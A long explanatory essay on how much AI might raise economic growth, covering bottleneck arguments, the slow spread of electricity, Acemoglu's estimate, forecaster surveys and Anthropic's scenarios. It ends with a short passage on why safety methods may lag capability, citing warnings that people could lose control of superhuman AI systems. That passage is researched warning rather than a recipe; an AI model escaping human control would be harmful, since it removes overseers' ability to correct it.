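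Both criticisms are fair. But the incentive to fix bottlenecks has existed for decades, because Baumol's effect has been raising the price of services whose productivity grows slowly. Many of these services still improve slowly, so AI would have to expand what engineers can do about them.

Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population. They would help only with tasks they can do, and even an unlimited number of them could not repair a leaking toilet. His proposal that people and machines might do bottleneck tasks together seems more promising, because a nurse with better tools may care for more patients even if nobody can automate nursing. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building models with them.

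Jones and Tonetti agree that growth would explode if machines could do every task, so on this point the two sides differ mainly about timing. They list several tasks that people will probably keep for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. A sufficiently good robot could fix a toilet or rewire the building. It could perhaps care for the patient too, if the family accepted it. Professional sport is different because its audience wants to watch people.

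Whether demand for things people prefer humans to provide, such as concerts, could hold growth down depends on how much people would spend on them once machines supplied everything else. Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows that even a very mild preference for human work could, in theory, keep labour's share of income high, because machine-made goods might become so plentiful that nobody would pay much for more of them. He nevertheless thinks labour's share probably won't stay high in the long run. Many other goods may also stay scarce, and people at a concert give up time they could spend on what may by then be far better entertainment.

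Trammell is writing about who earns the income, and one of his arguments gives little support to predictions of explosive growth. If spending shifts from human performers to other kinds of scarce goods, labour loses its share of income, but the scarcity of those goods can still hold back growth.

### What GDP leaves out

AI could also change life a great deal without raising GDP much. Moll and Imas accept that GDP may not fully capture AI's benefits. Gulf Times' *AI will not supercharge GDP growth* predicts that AI will bring huge welfare gains almost for free. It cites the economist Martin Feldstein, who observed in 2017 that smartphones had many thousands of times the processing power of the largest computers of the 1960s. They let people communicate and share pictures on a far greater scale, yet the telecoms industry's share of GDP had hardly changed.

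The same article points out that much AI use may cancel itself out. If every company uses AI to make its advertising more persuasive, none gains on the others and consumers are no better off. Large amounts of impressive AI work could therefore add little to GDP or welfare.

Weak links are easy to confuse with benefits that GDP misses. When half the tasks became unlimited in the worked example, output only doubled, because people had little use for more of those goods without more of the rest. Even a perfect measure of output would have shown the same doubling. GDP does miss benefits that nobody pays for, such as a free chatbot's answer to a question that someone would have paid a lawyer to answer. A benefit can even lower GDP. If a cheap pill prevented dementia, families would spend less on care, and GDP would fall until the carers found other work.

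Daily life could therefore change much more than 4% growth suggests. But if the kind of explosion that growth models predict were under way, measured growth would very likely be higher than 4%. Those models rely on a vast expansion of robots, factories, data centres and power stations, and statisticians can count such investment much more easily than free advice.

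## Why AI may spread as slowly as electricity did

A machine that can do a task may still take a long time to come into wide use, because firms, workers and regulators first have to change how they operate. With electricity, this took about forty years. Some economists and computer scientists expect AI to spread at a similar pace, with its largest effects decades away even if the technology improves very fast.

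Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that AI may transform the world on the scale of electricity or the industrial revolutions, but over decades rather than "months or years". His view of the size of the change is close to Anthropic's, but he expects it to take much longer.

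### Four stages with four speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages that people often lump together. Narayanan illustrates them, in slides that the World Bank hosts, with AI that writes software:

- Researchers invent a method, in this case large language models.
- Companies build products with it, such as a code editor that writes part of the program.
- Early adopters try the products, and some people who can't program start making simple apps.
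- People and organisations adapt. Software might become so cheap to write that everyone has programs made to fit them.

Only the first stage moves at the speed of AI research. A product has to be reliable as well as capable. If an AI system gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, it will complete a twenty-step job without a mistake only about 82% of the time. That rate is impressive in a test but too low for paying a company's invoices unattended. Adopters then have to learn what the product is good for. Adaptation is slower still because it involves changing job descriptions, contracts, liability and law, and a better model does little to speed up processes such as hospital purchasing.

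Their 2026 writing keeps this framework but states its limits more openly. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI). He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation to study these bottlenecks. It called advanced AI transformative, and maintained that human and organisational change would limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities would.

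*At a glance* lists essays in which they apply the argument to particular jobs. In one from June, they argue that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't. In another, from February, they argue that AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper. This is plausible for lawsuits, where both sides can buy the same tools and use them to write longer arguments.

Because of the exception for self-improvement, someone who thinks AI will soon improve itself rapidly could accept nearly everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about ordinary technologies and still expect a fast transformation.

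### What factories had to rebuild

When economists were puzzled that computers had not produced the expected productivity gains, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) argued that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), the share was about 78% by 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

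Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned a long shaft that ran through the factory, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. The first factories to electrify mostly kept this arrangement. They installed a few large motors, each turning a shorter shaft for a group of machines. This "group drive" saved some energy but little money, because energy was only 0.5% to 3% of production costs.

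The large gains came from "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) describes how machines no longer had to stand where a shaft could reach them, so engineers could arrange them on a single floor in the order of the work. Materials moved faster and seldom had to backtrack. Moving them had accounted for over 20% of an average factory's wage bill, far more than energy ever cost. The buildings were also cheaper because their walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, and workers could alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

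To get the full benefits of electricity, an owner more or less had to build a new factory, even though the old one still worked. Cheap power from regional utilities arrived only after about 1914, after political changes freed the utilities from town-by-town regulation. When investment boomed in the 1920s, firms built plants designed around electricity. Manufacturing productivity had grown by less than 1% a year for some three decades. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

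Electrification accounts for an estimated quarter to half of the decade's growth in manufacturing productivity. David and Wright also stress the end of mass immigration from Europe, after which real industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier and employers put more effort into choosing and keeping good workers. Without that coincidence, the productivity surge might have been smaller or later, so nobody could have predicted its timing from the technology alone.

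*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) uses reports on individual factories in North Carolina to compare the same cotton mills before and after they electrified, and finds that they became more productive. National figures can't show whether electrified factories did better because of electricity or because well-run factories electrified first. The share of the state's cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% by 1926, so one industry could switch in about twenty years once conditions were right.

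Damron also found that factories using water power were slower to switch to electricity than those using steam, probably because they had more money sunk in the old equipment. Individual owners and partnerships were slower than corporations, which could raise money more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant sped up the switch, but only within 30 kilometres, since the grid was still small.

Two of these three obstacles look much lower for AI. A firm can rent a model by the month instead of borrowing to build a factory, and it already has internet access. Firms still have sunk investments in old software, procedures and habits, but they can replace these without rebuilding their premises.

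Cost shares differ even more. Replacing a steam engine with a motor could save only a sliver of total costs unless the owner also rebuilt the factory. Labour is more than half of costs in most rich economies, so an AI system that could simply take over a person's job would save a great deal in a firm that changed nothing else. The electricity comparison works well for AI as a tool. It works much less well for AI as a substitute for the worker, which is the case that the growth models assume. (Current systems are mostly somewhere in between, which is part of why this argument is so hard to settle.)

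### Why productivity can look worse first

In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), David listed what a new general-purpose technology needs around it, including equipment, skills, forms of organisation, regulation and "habits of mind". These typically take "decades, rather than years" to put in place. Much of this work costs money but isn't counted as output, so a useful technology can seem to reduce productivity for a while. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* applies this point to chatbots.

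*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, argues that statistics understate productivity growth while firms adapt to a new technology and overstate it later. Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a year. For one year, ten of them stop making things and redesign procedures around a new technology. Output falls to 90. Statisticians still count 100 workers, so they record a 10% fall in productivity, but they don't measure the better way of working that the firm has also produced. The next year all 100 work in production and make 120 units. The statistics now show a jump of a third, which is too high because part of the gain is a return on the previous year's unrecorded work.

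Measured productivity therefore dips below its true level and later rises above it, roughly tracing a J. For computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that true US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures.

The J-curve theory, in which productivity dips before it rises, is plausible, but anyone selling AI could also use it to excuse poor results. A technology that never works also costs money and produces nothing at first, so an early dip isn't evidence that gains will follow. David warned that gains were not assured and that firms might invest in "blind alleys". Comparing firms that adopt AI with similar firms that don't, as Damron did for electricity, would be a better test than waiting for productivity to rise.

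### How Acemoglu gets less than 1%

Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics. When something lowers the cost of certain tasks, TFP rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the saving. His calculation covers ten years and goes as follows:

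1. AI could affect about 20% of the tasks that people do, weighted by their value.
2. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of the economy (0.20 × 0.23).
3. AI saves about 27% of the labour cost of a task. This is the average of two experiments, one on business writing (40%) and one on customer support (14%).
4. Labour is a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%.
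5. TFP rises by 4.6% × 14.4%, or 0.66%, which is less than 0.07% a year.

He then lowers the result to 0.53%, because the experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Hard tasks, such as diagnosing a patient's cough, depend on context and have no clear measure of success, and he assumes that AI saves only about a quarter as much on them. (The figure of 0.71% that often appears in discussions of the paper comes from an earlier draft.)

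All the main inputs are old by the standards of AI. The 20% comes from a 2023 study in which people and GPT-4 judged which tasks language models could speed up. The writing experiment used the original ChatGPT, and the customer-support software was built on an even earlier model. The 23% comes from a study of when it would be profitable for a firm to develop a computer vision system, which recognises things in images. A language model that anyone can rent needs far less development for each new use, so the 23% is probably the weakest of the four inputs.

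Changing the inputs changes the answer in proportion.

| Tasks exposed | Share profitable | Saving in total cost | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 20% | 46% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 50% | 25% | 5.0% |

The last three rows are illustrations, not forecasts. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework but re-estimates its inputs from newer studies. It counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities, and projects that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035. That is more than twice Acemoglu's figure but still tiny compared with a tenfold rise in growth.

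But no inputs could make this formula produce explosive growth. Even if AI did every task and cut labour costs to zero, TFP would rise by only about 53% in ten years, or just over 4% a year. The formula describes small savings in an otherwise unchanged economy. It leaves out machines that build more machines, and Acemoglu also sets aside AI's effects on science, which he doesn't expect to be large within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical reply, argues that the paper's biggest problem is that it claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. This seems right. The estimate is a sensible account of what firms would save by using the AI tools of 2023 for existing work, and those savings are surprisingly small.

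### How far AI had spread by late 2026

ChatGPT spread faster than almost any earlier product. Analysts estimated that it had 100 million users two months after its release in November 2022. A survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. By comparison, personal computers had reached about 20% three years after their mass-market release.

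Narayanan and Kapoor replied that most of these people used it only occasionally, so it assisted with 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Trying a chatbot is also free, whereas a computer cost thousands of dollars. In their stages, early adoption was extremely fast, but that is weak evidence of how fast adaptation will be.

Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have recently used AI. Its original question covered only use in producing goods or services, and the share reporting such use rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, which immediately raised the figure, so the two series shouldn't be joined. On the broader question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures reported in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank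 of Minneapolis (*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*) and the economist Alex Tabarrok (*AI and Employment*).

That is about six percentage points a year. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI by around 2031. Electricity's share of factory power rose by about three points a year in the 1920s, so AI appears to be spreading about twice as fast. But the comparison overstates AI's progress, because a firm counts as a user if it has done anything at all with AI, while the electricity figure measures power that was driving machines.

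McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of surveyed firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The J-curve predicts rising investment with flat returns in the early years, but the same pattern would appear if the agents weren't much use.

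Software is a better place to look, because AI is good at programming and programmers adopted it early. *AI boosts worker productivity*, published by MIT Sloan in September 2026, describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Most of the gain was lost between writing code and producing software that people wanted. Review and testing, which had already become a constraint at Anthropic, presumably account for some of the loss. The rest may reflect users' limited time for new software, which better programming can't increase.

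AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (May 2026) judged that sceptics of large economic effects were "winning on points", but only for now. It also raised the possibility that AI could speed up its own adoption by automating compliance work and helping applications through regulatory approval. But drafting an application is only one part of getting it approved, and faster paperwork is unlikely to persuade a regulator who doesn't trust AI. Electricity took forty years to spread and computers took twenty, but two examples are weak evidence that AI will take even less time.

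AI's progress could speed up even though it has been slow so far. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The argument is sound, because AI systems might become able to redesign the workplaces that use them, which electric motors never could. If that happens, the forty years of electrification would be a bad guide to the last part of the change. For now, the coding study suggests that AI systems can't yet do this even in the industry that suits them best.

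### What people would want more of

Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, questions whether fast adoption would bring fast growth. In *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’*, published on 3 December 2026, she argues that most economic studies of AI examine how much it will raise productivity, but few examine what the extra productivity would be for. Growth comes from meeting needs that people value. Once a technology has solved a problem cheaply, that problem stops driving growth.

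Coyle's best example is light. In the mid-nineteenth century, an hour of comfortable reading light took about three hours of work to pay for, and by the late twentieth century it took less than half a second. People didn't buy twenty thousand times as much light as a result. Electricity generation is now about 2% of British GDP and printing 0.5%, although a modern economy could hardly exist without either. Coyle expects AI's share of the economy to shrink in the same way, while value moves towards trust, human relationships and things made by hand.

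This is partly Baumol's argument, with demand in place of costs. But a technology's small share of GDP today is a poor measure of how much it added to growth while it was spreading. Most of electricity's contribution to American growth in the 1920s appeared in the factories that used it, not in the power stations. If AI discovered a treatment for dementia or made housing much cheaper to build, its contribution would be counted under health and construction.

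Coyle thinks AI's potential for discovery is immense, and that its effect on growth will depend on how much the discoveries matter to people. Her argument is therefore stronger against forecasts that treat any increase in AI output as growth, even code that nobody downloads, than against the claim that growth could be high. Many problems that people would pay to have solved are still unsolved, and most of the world can't afford many of the solutions that already exist.

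## How large and how soon, as forecasters see it

A forecast of AI's effect on the economy includes both the date when AI will be able to do most of the work people do and the date when that ability will show up in economic output. For electricity, the equivalent dates were about forty years apart. People who seem to disagree about AI may just be predicting different milestones.

Overall economic growth can also look normal while a small part of the economy grows very fast. In *Import AI 459*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) described a paper by economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada. The paper puts growth in the American "AI economy" at 2,000% a year and discusses why this is hard to see in GDP. The sector's small size could be part of the reason. A sector that makes up 0.01% of GDP can grow 21-fold and add only 0.2 percentage points to growth.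 But a second such year would add more than four points, so this growth would soon show up in GDP unless prices fell about as fast as quantities rose, as they did with computer chips.

### When AI could do the work

METR's time horizon is a common yardstick for the first date. METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it succeeds at 50% of the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

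METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024, though later measurements show slightly slower growth. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

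The forecast depends heavily on whether the horizon doubles every four months or every seven. Suppose it was 16 hours in March 2026. It would then reach a working year, or about 2,000 hours, in mid-2028 at the faster rate and in spring 2030 at the slower one.

METR can no longer check which path the best systems are on. In March 2026 it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon at "at least 16 hours", but it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and it has too few that are long enough. To add longer tasks, it would have to find out how long skilled people take to do jobs that last for weeks.

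Even a perfectly measured horizon wouldn't show when AI will be able to do most work. An AI that succeeds half the time is far too unreliable for most paid jobs. Software tasks with a clear right answer are also easier to score, and probably easier to automate, than the work of a ward nurse or a site manager.

Forecasters disagree widely about that date. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus, a website that collects its users' predictions, listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster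 in 2047. These dates assume AGI arrives before 2100, so the year by which it becomes more likely than not would be later.

Part of the gap comes from definitions. The Institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. AI could do most office work years before it beat the best tax lawyers and novelists. But the Institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which is some reason to prefer dates earlier than 2050.

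### What economists expect to follow

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked about both dates separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed economists, AI industry staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. The final sample included 69 economists and 52 people from AI industry and policy. Respondents answered carefully, taking eight hours on average, but they are an unusual group because only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey.

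Respondents considered three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
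- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Research that took years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Economists on average gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The programming part of the slow scenario may already have arrived by METR's measure, since Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about twelve hours in February 2026. That isn't conclusive, because METR's tasks are tidier than freelance clients' requests, but 39% looks high for the slow scenario in 2030.

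Taking everything into account, the median economist expected US growth of 2.5% a year in 2025–29. That is above the usual official forecast of about 2%, but close to growth over the previous five years. Under the rapid scenario, the median economist expected 3.3% a year in the same period and 3.5% in 2045–49. The AI experts expected 3.7% and then 5.3%, and no group expected growth near 30%.

The low figure for 2025–29 makes sense because most of those years come before AI has the abilities in question. The figure for 2045–49 is much more surprising. These economists assumed that by 2030 machines could do most physical and mental work as cheaply and reliably as people, yet they expected growth fifteen years later to be one percentage point higher than otherwise. Even their median 90th-percentile forecast for those years was 7%.

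In their written reasons, the economists mostly pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, ageing populations and shortages of energy and chips. Many expected AI to reduce the number of workers as well as raise output. In the rapid scenario, the share of adults working or looking for work falls from 62% to 55% by 2050, and Karger and colleagues attribute about ten million of the lost jobs to AI.

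Forecasts this low are hard to reconcile with the theory of machines that build machines, since fifteen years is a long time for firms to leave profitable robots unbuilt. Respondents may not have fully accepted the scenario. Those who departed from it most commonly assumed slower progress in robotics, which would leave physical tasks as weak links. Karger and colleagues also suggest that people may have stuck too closely to the historical growth figures the survey displayed beside each question. The survey is good evidence that economists don't expect explosive growth, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if the rapid scenario came true.

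Beliefs about AI capability may be changing faster than beliefs about economic growth. In February 2026, members of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular expert panel gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities than Karger's respondents had, but their economic forecasts were nearly the same.

### Whether they disagree about AI or about economics

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. Their estimates of AI's contribution to annual growth range from 0.07 percentage points (Acemoglu) to 30 (the GATE model). Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". For example, Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years, while Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who estimated 18%, assumed that it would do everything within twenty.

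Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by breaking down the variance (the spread of possible growth rates) in the economists' forecasts for 2025–29.

| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Differences between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
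| Differences between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the economics therefore accounts for about fifty times as much of the spread as disagreement about AI. (Both are small next to plain uncertainty, which is perhaps the most sensible thing in the survey.)

But the 0.3% is small partly because these economists expect rapid AI progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. That gap of 13 percentage points changes the overall growth forecast by only 0.13 points. If they expected rapid progress to bring growth of 20%, the same gap would change the forecast by more than two points, and disagreement about AI would look important.

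The two findings are compatible. Published models differ largely because they assume different AI capabilities. Economists told to assume the same capabilities still disagree about the economic effects, and most expect far smaller effects than the more dramatic models predict. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people could also interpret "rapid" AI progress differently, which would make some disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics.

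A modeller's own forecast can also differ from the model's result. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, saying that he doesn't personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. His colleagues Potlogea and Ho said that work on the model had made them more inclined to think explosive growth is possible in a wider range of cases, which is a weaker claim than predicting it.

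### Anthropic's three scenarios

A model that Korinek and colleagues wrote for Anthropic in September 2026 calculates what different assumptions about AI would mean for the American economy up to 2030. Users choose how many tasks AI can affect, how widely people use it for those tasks, how much it improves each one, how often it replaces workers instead of helping them, and how many new human tasks appear for each one it takes over. Two more settings determine how easily displaced workers find other jobs.

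The model divides workers into those in "cognitive" occupations, such as management, sales and office work, which AI can affect directly, and those in other occupations, such as construction, which it can't. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, as in the example of the driver's average speed, so weak links limit growth here too. Capital becomes more expensive as firms demand more of it, because data centres take time to build.

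| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| US GDP in 2030, at 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Growth by 2030 | Less than half a point higher | About twice the normal rate | 15% a year |
| Workers' share of income (about 60% today) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents the results for general readers, compares the modest scenario to the internet. The substantial scenario would have a bigger effect than the internet or the railways. In the extreme scenario, AI is better than people at the vast majority of knowledge work, firms adopt it quickly, and the economy doubles every four and a half years. This scenario would probably require AI that improves itself.

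In the substantial scenario, use of AI lags well behind its capability. By 2030 AI can do half of all knowledge work, most of it without help, but people still do most knowledge-work tasks without AI. The research organisation RAND simulated 2025 to 2045 and found that embracing AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster, which falls between Anthropic's substantial and extreme cases.

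Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say they aren't predictions. In a simulation by coauthor Charles Jones and Tonetti, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if machines keep improving at their past pace. Jones hasn't necessarily changed his mind, because the new model shows what would follow from much faster automation, without predicting whether it will happen.

Some of the model's omissions make its projections too low, and others make them too high. It leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. It also includes only weak feedback from AI to research: faster discovery raises labour productivity by well under 1% in all three scenarios, because physical tasks still hold research back. The paper calls this "likely a lower bound". With such weak feedback, the model can't produce anything like the six-year path to infinite output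 that Korinek helped to simulate elsewhere. In the other direction, it leaves out catastrophes, financial crises, political responses and the possibility that displaced workers stop spending. Some reviewers told Anthropic that the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one already understated what the data show.

In August, Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities, its use and the other assumptions in the model. The typical answers imply that GDP in 2030 will be 8% to 10% higher than it would be without AI, or about two extra points of growth a year. Yet when Karger and colleagues asked the public directly about growth, the median answer was 2.4% for 2025–29, which leaves little room for extra growth from AI. The samples and dates differ, but people may well expect a lot from AI without working out what it would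 do to GDP. The economists in Karger's survey might have done the same.

### What Anthropic's leaders say

Clark described the extreme scenario to a much larger audience on 17 October 2026, at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok. According to a Reuters account carried in Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), he said one of Anthropic's internal models projected that, under certain conditions, US output would rise by almost 50% by 2030, from just over $30 trillion to $44 trillion. He admitted that this sounded "very outlandish".

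Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* identifies the figure as Anthropic's extreme scenario and quotes Clark's condition for it, that AI models "diffuse into the economy in the coming year". The rise of almost 50% includes ordinary growth. The model projects GDP of about $33.5 trillion in 2030 without AI, so AI's contribution is the 32% above that level.

Clark also said that growth on this scale would need new industries and inventions, and cited AI's effect on science as support. But in the model, almost all the growth comes from AI doing existing knowledge work, and very little comes from faster discovery. Evidence that AI has started to solve hard mathematical problems therefore doesn't bear much on whether this scenario will happen.

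Clark said in a lecture, published two days later in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), that the "singularity", by which he meant a drastic speeding-up of science and technology driven by AI, had already begun. In March 2025 he had been "relatively bearish" about AI's effect on growth, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*. Changing his mind after new evidence counts in his favour, but he has a large stake in a company that benefits if people believe him.

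In his best-known economic forecast, Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, as Karger and colleagues note. The median economist in their survey expected only 6% in 2030, even in the rapid scenario. Amodei's warning roughly matches the extreme scenario, the most dramatic of three from his company, Anthropic. In that scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, which would probably put the overall rate above 10%.

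The table sets the two dates side by side.

| Forecast | When AI can do the work | US growth |
|---|---|---|
| Karger's economists, overall view | 14% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030 | 2.5% a year in 2025–29 and in 2045–49 |
| Karger's economists, rapid scenario | By 2030, assumed | 3.3% in 2025–29, 3.5% in 2045–49 |
| Karger's superforecasters, rapid scenario | By 2030, assumed | 3.7%, then 4.0% |
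| Karger's AI experts, rapid scenario | By 2030, assumed | 3.7%, then 5.3% |
| Anthropic, substantial scenario | Half of knowledge work by 2030 | About twice the normal rate by 2030 |
| Anthropic, extreme scenario | Most knowledge work by 2030 | 15% by 2030 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2032 | Not asked |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2050, if before 2100 | Not asked |

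### What 2028 could settle

So far, AI has had little effect on the labour market as a whole. Korinek and colleagues point out that this fits both the modest scenario and the first years of a more extreme one. In their model, the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so 2028 is the first year in which growth figures could distinguish them.

To be 32% ahead by 2030, the economy would have to grow by about 12% a year from 2028. If it grew by only 4% in 2028, it would need to grow by about 16% in each of the next two years, which is more than the scenario's peak. Growth of 4% or less in 2028 would make $44 trillion by 2030 very unlikely. It wouldn't strictly prove Clark wrong, because he could say that AI hadn't spread in time. By October 2027 it should be clear whether firms have handed over most of their knowledge work to AI, as his forecast assumes.

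The economists' forecasts would look wrong only if growth were unexpectedly fast. One year of 10% growth, with the other four at 2.5%, would raise the average for 2025–29 to 4.0%, their median 90th-percentile forecast. Unless it was a recovery from a recession, such a year would also count strongly against the view of Moll and Imas, who called growth above 10% extremely unlikely for at least a decade. If AI added one percentage point to TFP growth in a single year, the gain would exceed Acemoglu's estimate for the whole decade, though economists would argue about how much of it was due to AI.

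The economists' more interesting claim is that growth stays near 3.5% even after AI surpasses people at most tasks. This can't be tested by 2028 unless such AI arrives early, because 3% growth without it wouldn't be evidence for or against the claim.

METR's trend gives a clearer test, if someone can build tasks long enough to measure it. In March 2026, the best systems could complete half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours. By March 2028, that task length will reach six months if it doubles every four months, or about one month if it doubles every seven. If the best systems still fail most month-long tasks by then, progress will have been slower than even the seven-month trend.

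The dates for general AI are harder to refute, because a median leaves half of the probability on either side. If "weakly general AI" hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, the Metaculus forecasters will have been a little too early, which is well within what they allowed for. AI that met the Forecasting Research Institute's definition by 2028 would be a much bigger surprise, because it would arrive more than twenty years before the median expert's date.

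## Why safety methods could fall behind capability

If AI systems can do month-long jobs by 2028, their developers will need ways to make such systems robustly safe by then too. Many researchers expect those methods to come late, for these reasons:

- Capability improves fairly predictably with computing power and money.
- Safety has no equally clear measure for developers to train towards.
- Current methods rely on people or weaker systems to judge what an AI system does, and judging gets harder as the system improves.
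- Developers test their methods on today's systems but need them to work on stronger ones.
- Some failures may not allow a second attempt.

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two founders of modern AI research, are the best-known proponents of this view. In 2024 they and 23 co-authors warned in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science*, that safety research was lagging. Both also contributed to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), in which Chan, Winter and colleagues warned that AI capabilities could far outpace society's ability to keep up, and that people could lose control of superhuman systems. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, its 2026 edition describes accelerating capabilities, and ways of reducing the risks aren't keeping up.

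The 2024 article and the September 2026 paper share seven authors, so the paper doesn't independently confirm the article. But the paper's authors also include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. AI companies have a commercial reason to call their systems powerful, but much less reason to admit that they can't yet make them safe.

### What passing a test leaves open

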